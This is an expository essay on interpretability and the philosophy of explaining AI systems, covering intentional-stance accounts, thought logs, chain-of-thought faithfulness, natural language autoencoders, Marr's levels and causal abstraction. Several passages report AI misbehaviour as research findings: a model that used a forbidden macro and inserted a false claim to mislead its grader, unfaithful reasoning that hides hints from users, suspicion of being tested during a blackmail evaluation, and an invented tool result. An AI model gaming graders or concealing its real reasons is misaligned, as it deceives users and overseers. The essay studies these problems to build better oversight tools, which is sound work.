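Newell's definition gives an observer ways to defend the principle against apparent counterexamples. If the robot ignores the ramp, the observer can always say that it didn't know about the ramp or had some other goal. These explanations are limited because Newell takes goals to be fairly stable, and the observer can check what the robot's sensors could detect. An observer who has to invent a new goal for every action can't predict the next one.

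### Dennett's test

Dennett also argues from prediction, but he compares the intentional stance with the alternatives. Even the designers of a good chess computer can't feasibly predict its moves from its electronics or its program. An opponent can predict them better by assuming that the computer wants to win and working out its best move. Dennett considers the intentional stance warranted where it yields predictions that people couldn't feasibly get from the other stances.

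Dennett argues that the intentional stance is more than a convenience for people who know too little physics. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders some shares. The Martians would still miss a real pattern if they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

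Dennett's test excludes ascriptions of beliefs and desires that don't improve our predictions. Someone could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we could predict that without the ascription.

The stance fails when a system is not rational enough. If a fault makes a chess program overvalue its knights, an opponent who expects the best move will predict the wrong one, and will have to learn something about the program's design to do better. The test is also based only on behaviour, so it gives no grounds for ascribing different reasons to the small loan network and the list of eight decisions, which behave identically.

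Language models are a harder case than chess computers, whose goal is obvious. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that observers can reasonably guess an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but that researchers disagree about what drives language models have, if any. Observers can also check what people say against what they do. If someone calls a bridge safe but refuses to cross it, we doubt that they believe it. A model that only produces text offers no such check, so when it contradicts itself, it's unclear which statement should count as its belief.

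### Chalmers' thought log

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl, not only his behaviour, could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) asks the same question about AI systems, where it is less hypothetical because researchers have nearly complete access to the weights and activations. The goal is to infer the system's *propositional attitudes* from these computational facts and facts about its environment. Propositional attitudes are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition, for example that it is hot outside.

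To explain a system by its beliefs and goals, we need to know more than which concepts are active in it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the system holds a proposition as a belief or as a goal. A credit program might represent that banks often refuse loans to members of some group as a belief about the world, or as a goal. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) similarly suggests that whether a system is trustworthy seems to depend on its beliefs and desires.

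Chalmers' central challenge is to build a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. For example, a chess program's log might have four entries: the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is probably impossible, since anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless similar claims. The log could therefore be limited to active judgements, which a network would encode in its activations and not just in its weights. Chalmers would also like to add *reason logging*, which links each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. If a program refuses someone's application, the applicant would need this kind of log to find out which fact the program acted on, since an entry for the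 refusal alone wouldn't show it.

No existing method produces such a log, but Chalmers finds partial progress in four:

| Method | What it has achieved | Why it falls short of a thought log |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing: damage a network's activations, then restore them layer by layer to see which bring back an answer | Located "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in GPT-J | Tests one fact at a time, which researchers have to choose in advance |
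| Probing: train a classifier to read a proposition from activations | Read the positions of pieces from a network that plays the board game Othello | Researchers need to know when the proposition is true; not clearly applicable to goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | Found directions for millions of apparent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge | Mostly finds single concepts, not propositions or attitudes |
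| Chain of thought: have a model write out its intermediate steps | Produces ready-made propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | The steps may be inaccurate, and leave out much of what happens inside |

Researchers may be able to close some of these gaps. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the network had bound to which country. Together, the probes could extract propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. But the method covers only the kinds of proposition its designers planned for.

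An account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than an account of its attitudes, and Chalmers doesn't claim that attitudes give the single best explanation. But an account of attitudes is easier for people to follow, gives reasons, and captures generalisations that the algorithmic account may miss. Using the two accounts for these different purposes seems fair, provided the system really acts on the attitudes in the log.

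### Agents with explicit beliefs and desires

Some systems come close to having a thought log because their designers built them around beliefs and goals. A *BDI agent* (for belief, desire, intention) is a program that explicitly stores its beliefs and goals, along with a library of plans that each have conditions for their use. When the agent has a goal, it looks for a plan whose conditions its beliefs satisfy. Once it selects one, the goal becomes an intention and the agent starts carrying out the plan.

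Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems*, describe a tool that records these events automatically and presents them at two levels of detail. They apply it to a standard teaching example with a domestic robot and its owner, who is also a software agent and wants beer. The table follows the owner's desire for beer, with the tool's wording slightly shortened:

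| Event | Detailed account for a developer | Account by beliefs and desires for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| The goal arises | Goal get(beer) created, state: pending | I have a new desire, get(beer) |
| The agent commits to it | Plan options listed; plan selected; intention 1 created, state: running | I committed to this desire, and it became an intention |
| The agent acts | Current step of intention 1; action executed | I executed the action because of this intention |
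| The agent succeeds | Intention 1 removed; goal removed because achieved | I have satisfied my desire |

Yan and colleagues call the detailed account the "implementation level", but it lists steps of the agent's reasoning, so it is an algorithmic description in the sense used here. The tool derives the other account from it using fixed rules. For example, when the log records that the agent removed one belief and added another, the tool can report that the agent updated a belief.

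An explanation of this kind gives the agent's real reasons, because the program uses the stored beliefs and goals to select a plan. But the shorter account leaves out the alternative plans and their conditions, so a developer who wants to know why the agent chose a bad plan still needs the longer one. Neither account goes beyond what the programmer wrote. If someone asks why the owner wants beer, the tool can only report that this was an initial desire.

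### Stated and operative reasons

A language model has no such list of beliefs and goals for a tool to consult, but it can write down reasons. *Reasoning models* do this routinely because developers train them to write out a chain of thought before answering. The main objection to relying on this text is that the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by "carrying the 1", a plausible method that it hadn't used.

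To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask a question with and without a cue, such as a suggested answer. If the model's answer changes, they check whether its reasoning mentioned the cue. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that reasoning models, too, can fail to mention a cue that influenced them.

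*Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to models from several developers and compares each model's chain of thought with its final answer. The difference can be enormous:

| Model | Chains of thought that acknowledge the hint | Final answers that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

A user who sees only these models' final answers will almost never learn about the hint, even though a developer could usually find it in the chain of thought. Models in every family also acknowledged hints that exert social pressure, such as a user's stated opinion, less often than hints that involve breaking a rule. But these rates depend on the grader. One automatic grader judged 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another judged 82.6% faithful, and they disagreed most about hints that appeal to a user's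 opinion. Small differences between models in such studies therefore mean little.

Hints are also an artificial case, because the researchers know in advance what to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of odd behaviour in ordinary use. Its system, CHIVE, gives a model real users' prompts and flags unexpected responses. For each flagged response, an AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which edits change the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program with a random-number function. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of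 working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the chain of thought, which was sometimes unfaithful. They also trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, which improved the models' predictions in new settings, including tests with hints. Training models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour, which people usually want, has so far had mixed results.

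### Translating activations into sentences

Another response to unfaithful reasoning is to read a model's activations instead of its written reasoning. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. In one test, the researchers trained a model to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. An oracle that received this model's activations could name the goal of the game and the secret word.

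The researchers had chosen the word themselves, so they could check the answer. It is harder to check what such a reader has learned from activations in an ordinary conversation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and base its answer on that text. Its answer could then be correct about the conversation but reveal nothing about how the model processed it.

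*Natural language autoencoders* produce descriptions without anyone asking a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns an activation into a short English text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone. Training rewards them for a close match, which they measure as

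score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which usually brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6–0.8 in the three Claude models studied.

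Descriptions of a model's activations can suggest reasons that don't appear in its written output. Claude Mythos Preview once had to do a task without using macros. It used one anyway and included a line in its program declaring that it had used none. Its written output didn't explain the line, but according to the descriptions of its activations, the line was a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

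Nobody can look up what an activation means, so the researchers check such descriptions in several indirect ways, such as editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that needed a rhyme for "grab it", the description suggested that it planned to use "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then replaced "rabbit", most often with "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

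Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether the method can detect that a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model wrote nothing of the kind. The descriptions indicated this suspicion 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of problems in a common programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The rate fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

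Individual descriptions contain many errors, such as quotations that don't appear in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise focusing on general themes and on claims that recur at several points in the text, since both are more often true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Someone could find a book from the description "the red book on the second shelf" without learning what it is about. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this objection with an experiment that began the training with implausible statements instead of Claude's sensible guesses. The resulting system rebuilt activations nearly as well as the usual kind, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction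 score therefore doesn't show that a description is accurate, and confidence in the description has to come from other evidence, such as the edits and the training data.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report more direct tests on the small model Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked it to judge a text's date, or its author's age or native language. For nearly every wording of these questions, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had picked up but didn't use when answering from the text. In another test, a tool that Qwen needed was broken, and it invented a result. Some descriptions then contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as invented. But longer training made the descriptions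 worse on some tests, such as dating a text, even as the reconstruction score kept rising. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate.

Finding out which of the contents a model acted on is much harder. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered the last one wrongly, they checked whether removing the mark changed its answer, and whether a judge could tell this from a description. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar result with CHIVE, where they asked an AI agent to predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders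 than with the conversation alone. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

These methods have done better at finding motives that researchers planted. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had natural language autoencoders, and in under 3% when it had only other tools. A motive that affects so many habits may be easier to find in activations than the cause of a single answer. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder made for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, with a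 noticeable loss of quality only in the largest model they tested. This helps audits because developers often retrain a model many times.

### When a belief is more than a useful fiction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes call the states they find "beliefs". Some philosophers would object that only a system with a mind can believe anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion of attitude, which lets even a thermostat represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. He has since proposed calling such states "quasi-beliefs". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) replies that we must eventually decide whether a language model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to "quasi-desire" to know more about its user. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita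 argues that interpretivism, the view that a system has mental states if we can interpret it as having them, ascribes too many mental states to AI.

One can explain a system's behaviour by its beliefs without deciding whether it has a mind, but one still needs evidence that the ascribed state exists inside the system and functions as a belief. Chalmers takes two conditions from philosophical theories of mental content. The state should carry information about a fact, meaning that it normally occurs when the fact holds. The system should also use the state in a way that makes sense if the fact holds. The Othello network meets both conditions. Researchers could read from its activations whether a square held a black piece, and when they changed the activations to indicate a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

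A belief should also be reasonably stable. Researchers have edited GPT-J so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model will advise people to fly to Rome to see it. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit affects several answers, but not all those we would expect to change if the model believed that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

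A single sentence may not capture a belief exactly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that someone who believes they left something at home may have no definite belief about whether they left it on the bed. There may be no fact about precisely which proposition they believe, and the same is presumably true of machines.

Distinguishing a belief from other states with the same content takes more evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation and altered the model's activations to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. They conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation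 of the instructions, or a mere tendency towards certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way. Newell's principle suggests distinguishing these by changing the model's goal, because a belief leads to different actions when combined with different goals. A model that believed even numbers earned a reward should choose odd ones if its goal were to avoid the reward, whereas a mere tendency to produce even numbers would not change with the goal.

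Šekrst and Geld make the same objection about tests. Like a belief about being tested, a state that merely registered how artificial a prompt looks would be more common in tests than in real conversations, and would become rarer as the tests became more realistic. To tell them apart, researchers could give a model good evidence that an artificial-looking task is real, or that a realistic one is a test. The state should follow the evidence if it is a belief, and the look of the prompt if it only registers artificiality.

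## Using several levels, depending on who asks

A safety researcher has good reason to ask whether a model believes it is being tested, but the answer is no use to a rejected loan applicant or an engineer choosing chips for a self-driving car. If people need different things from an explanation, there may be no level that is best for all of them. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* develops this idea into a framework for explainable AI. It builds on Humphreys' definition of opacity, in which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. People with different roles lack different knowledge, so Zednik suggests that there are many black box problems instead of one.

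### Six roles around a loan program

The framework's main example is a program that uses data such as an applicant's income, date of birth and address to estimate the risk of lending to them. Zednik takes the example from Tomsett and colleagues, who distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to such a program. Zednik then works out which of Marr's questions each role involves. The computational level covers *what* the program does, meaning which output it gives for each input, and *why* it does that, meaning which facts or regularities in the world make the output appropriate. The algorithmic level covers *how* the program gets from input to output, and the implementation level covers *where* in the hardware this happens.

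| Role | In the loan example | What the person needs to know | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the data | That the program expects dates in the order year, month, day | what |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk | why |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Which factors led to the decision | why |
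| Data-subject | An earlier customer whose records the developers used for training | Which personal data the program draws on | why |
| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer | Whether the program associates a foreign birthplace with high risk | why |
| Creator | A developer or hardware engineer | Which internal variables to change, and which components run them | how, where |

The difference between "what" and "why" is clearest when a program has learned the wrong thing. In a well-known but probably apocryphal story, a neural network was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. It labelled the photographs correctly, but the friendly tanks all stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. A list of photographs and labels would answer the "what" question without revealing any problem, whereas the answer to the "why" question is that the network was telling sunny photographs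 from cloudy ones.

People other than a system's creators sometimes ask "where" questions. After a fatal accident, investigators may have to recover data from a self-driving car's hardware. A bank's customer may want to know in which country its servers process personal data, because the rules differ between countries.

Zednik concludes that several of these people don't need to look inside the program, only at the world it responds to. That seems right for the executor, who has to know what a score of 0.794 means for a customer's likely repayments, but it isn't always right for the applicant. If either a missing income or an earlier default would have led to the same refusal, the applicant may ask why the program refused, meaning which of the two it acted on. Only someone who knows the program's steps can answer that "why" question.

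### Which technique answers which question

An *input heatmap* marks the parts of an input that contributed most to an output. One way to make it is to divide responsibility for the output among the units of the previous layer, then repeat this layer by layer back to the input. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the map shows which pixels led to the answer "2". This answers a "what" question in detail. An operator can also use the map to find mistakes. If a risk score looks far too high and the map shows that a wrongly formatted date of birth strongly influenced it, the date is a more likely cause than a misspelt surname that had little influence.

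If the marked pixels together look like a 2, Zednik thinks the map also answers the "why" question, because it shows that the network responds to the right thing. But networks often learn regularities that people don't recognise, and then the map answers only the "what" question. LIME may help then, though it may oversimplify what the network does.

"How" questions need other methods. Bau and colleagues studied networks that generate pictures of churches and found groups of units associated with trees. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared without any loss of picture quality. Switching off the units that caused visual flaws improved the pictures. This method works only when a few units are responsible for a feature.

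*Diagnostic classifiers*, now usually called probes, can also find information that is spread over many units. Hupkes and colleagues used them on networks that read expressions such as this one from left to right:

5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)

To compute 5 − (2 − 3), a network might evaluate the innermost brackets first, in which case it should represent 2 − 3, or −1, after reading the 3. It might instead keep a running total and flip the signs where necessary, in which case it should represent 5 − 2 + 3, or 6. The classifiers' outputs fitted the running total better. However, the researchers could test only procedures they had already thought of, and Zednik points out that a diagnostic classifier doesn't show how to change a network's behaviour.

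More recent techniques fit into the same scheme:

| Question | Techniques in Zednik's analysis | Later techniques |
|---|---|---|
| What | Heatmaps, LIME | Sufficient reasons; editing prompts to see which changes affect the answer |
| Why | Heatmaps and LIME, if people recognise what they highlight | Comparing a model's errors with the text it learned from |
| How | Feature detectors, diagnostic classifiers | Tracing and suppressing features; natural language autoencoders, where interventions support their descriptions |
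| Where | Feature detectors, if a few units run on dedicated hardware | Rerunning a request with the order of additions on the chip held fixed |

For Zednik, "where" refers to physical components. An ordinary chip has no part reserved for the 28 neurons that do much of Llama's adding, so their discovery answers a "how" question. Many researchers who study networks would call it a finding about implementation.

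### Two research programmes

Two groups have since used Marr's levels to organise research on neural networks. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) draw mainly on neuroscience. Alexander Ku and colleagues, in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, draw mainly on cognitive psychology. Both describe many methods, of which the table gives one per level:

| Level | He and colleagues | Ku and colleagues |
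|---|---|---|
| Computational | Test behaviour with unnatural inputs. Pictures of a cat with an elephant's skin showed that some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape | Work out from the training objective where a model is likely to go wrong |
| Algorithmic | Train probes to find out what information a layer contains. Probes found grammatical structure in language models | Ask for similarity ratings. GPT-3 rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as people do, and its ratings fit a helix |
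| Implementation | Compare a component's activity in tasks that involve a certain function and tasks that don't | Replace activations at one place in the network and see whether the output changes |

He and colleagues use deception to show how the questions differ. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and what a model achieves by lying. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementation level, they would look for the layers or units involved. He and colleagues observe that most research has focused on implementation. They suspect that nobody has yet described behaviours such as deception well enough in language models to know what mechanism to look for.

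### Counting lists, from GPT-4 to 2026

The best-known computational-level result about language models is GPT-4's uneven counting, with 97% accuracy for lists of 30 letters and 17% for lists of 29. McCoy and colleagues explain such errors by analysing text prediction as Bayesian inference. On this analysis, the probability of an answer depends on how well it fits the prompt and on how common it is in general:

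P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

If a model counted a list perfectly, the first factor would rule out every wrong number and the second wouldn't matter. But suppose its count leaves 29 and 30 equally likely, and 30 is four times as common in text. The model should then favour 30 by four to one, even if the list has 29 items. The same analysis fits GPT-4's results in another test, where it decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the message was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely series of words.

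GPT-4 dates from 2023, and these figures no longer describe current models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests, but not the counting test, with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens before giving an unlikely answer. The researchers think o1's training probably combined text prediction with practice at reasoning, so they would expect traces of both.

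Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a similar task: counting identical items, such as a row of *a*'s separated by commas. Each model was almost always right up to some limit and nearly always wrong soon after it. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627; Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Since at least half the limits were 50 or more, the accuracy gap between counting 29 and 30 items has probably closed for most models.

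Past the limit, many wrong answers are round numbers, as one might expect from a system that learned from text. But 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past the limit were exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when Dai and Fan asked for the number in words or as separate digits, so it must have lost the hundred before writing the final answer. The frequency of numbers in text doesn't explain this error, but a fault in the procedure might.

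Reasoning didn't help in this test. Across 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median change in the limit was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Dai and Fan suggest that a note such as "40 so far" is useless in a row of identical items, because the model can't find the place where it made the note.

By contrast, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that reasoning improves counting in long texts, and models the two ways of counting differently. Without reasoning, the model's internal estimate is the true number *N* plus random noise, whose standard deviation σ grows in proportion to *N*. The answer is right if the estimate rounds to *N*, which has the probability

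*p* = 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 1% of *N*, for example, accuracy is about 90% for 30 items and 38% for 100. With reasoning, the model counts in steps that can each fail, and as long as failures are rare, the error rate rises roughly in line with the number of items. The paper warns that a good fit to the data doesn't prove that the steps really fail independently. Error patterns can narrow down the possible algorithms, but they rarely leave only one.

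Researchers can also measure a model's preferences among answers directly. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses ciphers that shift every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. It gives Gemma and Llama models random strings and records which of the 26 shifts they choose. A random string contains no message, so every shift is equally plausible, and any stable preference must come from the model.

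### Separate answers or joined ones

Pluralism about levels can mean that each level answers a different question and doesn't depend on the others. *Solving the Black Box Problem* comes close to this view, since it treats physical, mathematical and rational explanations as equally legitimate, with the choice between them depending on a person's role. Pluralism can also mean that the levels constrain one another, so a good explanation has to combine them. He et al. hold this view. Knowing a system's task narrows the search for its algorithm, and knowing its parts rules out algorithms that those parts couldn't carry out.

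Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, also defend joining the levels, because they think a system should be trusted only if people can both predict and control it. A bank has to be able to predict that its credit program will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker has to know what to change if a car's vision system overlooks cyclists. A decision tree fitted to a network's behaviour may predict its outputs well, but the tree's branches need not correspond to anything in the network that an engineer could change. Pictures that strongly activate a single unit do suggest what to change, but not how the whole system will then behave.

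Budding and Zednik's example of a joined explanation is the *induction head*, a component of language models that helps them continue patterns. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the induction head looks up what followed it and makes the same continuation more likely. Researchers started from the ability to learn from examples in the prompt and looked for its source in the smallest network that had it. They then found induction heads in a large model too, and the ability declined when they removed them.

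Models' counting errors are further evidence for joining the levels. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven openly available models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B was right every time for ten items and 5% of the time for eleven. It often gave a nearby even number when the true number was odd, and so did a version trained to reason. When Llama 3.1-70B erred, it nearly always counted too low. All these models learned by predicting text, so that training objective alone can't explain why they fail differently.

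When a model answered wrongly, probes could recover the true count from its activations in 85 to 96% of cases, so the models had apparently computed the count but did not output it. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to repair this by multiplying the output of a late MLP by −0.5. This corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. An engineer who knew only the pattern of errors might expect one repair to work for both model families.

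The view that each level answers its own question is right for most people who ask. A teller, for example, can enter dates correctly without knowing the program's steps. The view is less convincing as advice for people who have to give the explanations, because facts at one level can show that an answer at another is false. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the program refused the loan for lack of income. If a trace shows that the program never read the applicant's income, that reason is wrong, however well it fits the program's other decisions.

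### Whether the levels leak

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, considers Marr's scheme useful but calls it a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models. Where one level ends and the next begins tends to be a choice that researchers have to argue for. For example, Ku and colleagues list sparse autoencoders as a method for the implementation level, whereas He and colleagues list them under the algorithmic level. Keller and Eisenmann, in *Understanding Large Language Models*, draw the line lower, treating the computer's logic gates as the substrate and the network's matrix multiplications as the algorithm.

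In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) welcome such disagreements because they reveal hidden assumptions. One of their examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Critics said that it didn't really know what a ball or a paddle was. This might be a criticism of its objective, since training rewarded DQN only for its score and not for recognising objects. It might also be a criticism of its neural network, which may be badly suited to representing separate objects. The first problem calls for a different objective and the second for a different network, so critics and defenders who don't say which level they mean will misunderstand each other.

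Hamrick and Mohamed also show that an explanation's level depends on which system is being explained. The network that processes the screen is part of the implementation of DQN as a whole, but it is an algorithm if one is explaining only the program's vision. Stating the system and the question is usually enough to settle the level. Sparse autoencoders remain a borderline case, because a direction in the activations is evidence of both what a network represents and where. Angelou's objection is therefore a reason not to assign each method to one level, but "how" and "where" can be different questions even if one experiment answers both.

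### Whether the levels suit networks that nobody designed

Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, raises a more basic objection, that the idea of separate levels comes from things people build. Marr introduces the levels entirely with machines such as the cash register, then applies them to brains without comment. Dennett noticed that the levels match the stages of an engineering project: deciding what a device should do, working out a procedure and building the device. Because engineers work this way, a programmer can write in Python and ignore the machine code underneath.

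Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, argued that living things must have a similar structure. A watchmaker who first makes stable subassemblies is much more likely to finish a watch, and evolution likewise could hardly have produced complex organisms except from parts that were stable on their own. Chirimuuta doubts the analogy because evolution often puts existing parts to new uses, so its products tend to have connections running in all directions. In a brain, even the chemistry that keeps a cell alive may contribute to thinking. Researchers who assume separate levels may therefore underestimate how complex the brain is.

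People chose a trained network's objective, architecture and chips, and all three are well understood, but nobody designed the procedures that training produced. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that researchers still fail to predict many of the resulting abilities. Chirimuuta briefly discusses such self-organising networks and concedes that they may resemble organisms more closely than older machines do. But they lack the transparency that made machines useful for understanding organisms.

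A defender of levels can reply that they are only questions, and that one can ask how a network adds without assuming it has a separate part for adding. Chirimuuta largely accepts this, since people may be unable to understand complex systems without such simplifications. The objection is more serious for Newell, who held that levels are features of the systems themselves. He et al. note another difference from brains: researchers know a network's objective because its developers wrote it. They admit that this knowledge is of limited help, because a language model can do much more than its objective specifies, just as animals do much more than reproduce.

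Researchers can also test whether a network has separable parts. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama that can do most of what their layer contributes to addition without the layer's other neurons, which makes them something like one of Simon's subassemblies. By contrast, the counting repair corrected 84 of Qwen's answers but spoiled 182 others. This suggests that the layer does several things at once, although a more precise change might do less damage.

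## Does a trained network carry out one algorithm, or one logic?

When researchers say that 28 neurons in Llama add two numbers by rotation, they match events in the network with the steps of a procedure. If the same events matched a quite different procedure equally well, the match would not explain how Llama adds. The same problem can arise with claims about logic. Saying that a pattern of activity in a credit network stands for "the applicant has no income" helps to explain a refusal only if the pattern couldn't just as well stand for something else.

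Incompatible descriptions of the same network would be a bigger problem for some views of explanation than for others. Explaining a system by its steps, or by what its inner states represent, requires one correct description, or at least several compatible ones. People who explain it by its parts can accept many descriptions, because the weights are the same under all of them. Pluralists expect different questions to have different answers, but two incompatible answers to the same question would be a problem for them too.

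Descriptions that differ only in their level of detail are compatible. Llama's rules of thumb describe its neurons one at a time, and its rotations describe the same neurons in groups. Two descriptions conflict if, for instance, one implies that the network compares two inputs and uses the result, while the other implies that the network never uses it.

### Putnam, Searle and the wall

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. In 1992 John Searle argued along similar lines that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

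The argument depends on a very free mapping between physical states and program states. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A and C in four seconds. A wall also passes through four different states in that time, because its molecules never stop moving. If we let the wall's first and third states stand for A, its second for B and its fourth for C, the wall has run the program. With another mapping, it has run any other four-second program. If such a mapping were enough for computation, we would learn nothing about a chip or a brain from hearing that it computes something.

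Chalmers replied that an object implements a computation only if its causal structure matches the computation's. The mapping has to cover what the object would have done in other circumstances. If a key press would have sent the program from B to D, then some change to the wall must count as a key press and reliably lead to a state that stands for D. A program's state also has parts, such as the cells of a memory. Chalmers requires a separate part of the object for each one, and these parts must affect one another as the program's parts do. A chip meets these conditions for the program it runs, and a wall almost certainly doesn't meet them for WordStar. But a large neural network has billions of parts that affect one another, so it is much less obvious which algorithms the conditions exclude.

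### Causal abstraction and a circuit of three gates

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) expresses the requirement of matching causal structure as a formula. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value, usually from the values of other variables. Intervening on a model means replacing some of its rules, most simply by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

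Let *L* be the detailed model, here the network, and *H* the simpler one, here the algorithm. A map τ translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and a map ω translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(result of running *L* with *i*) = result of running *H* with ω(*i*)

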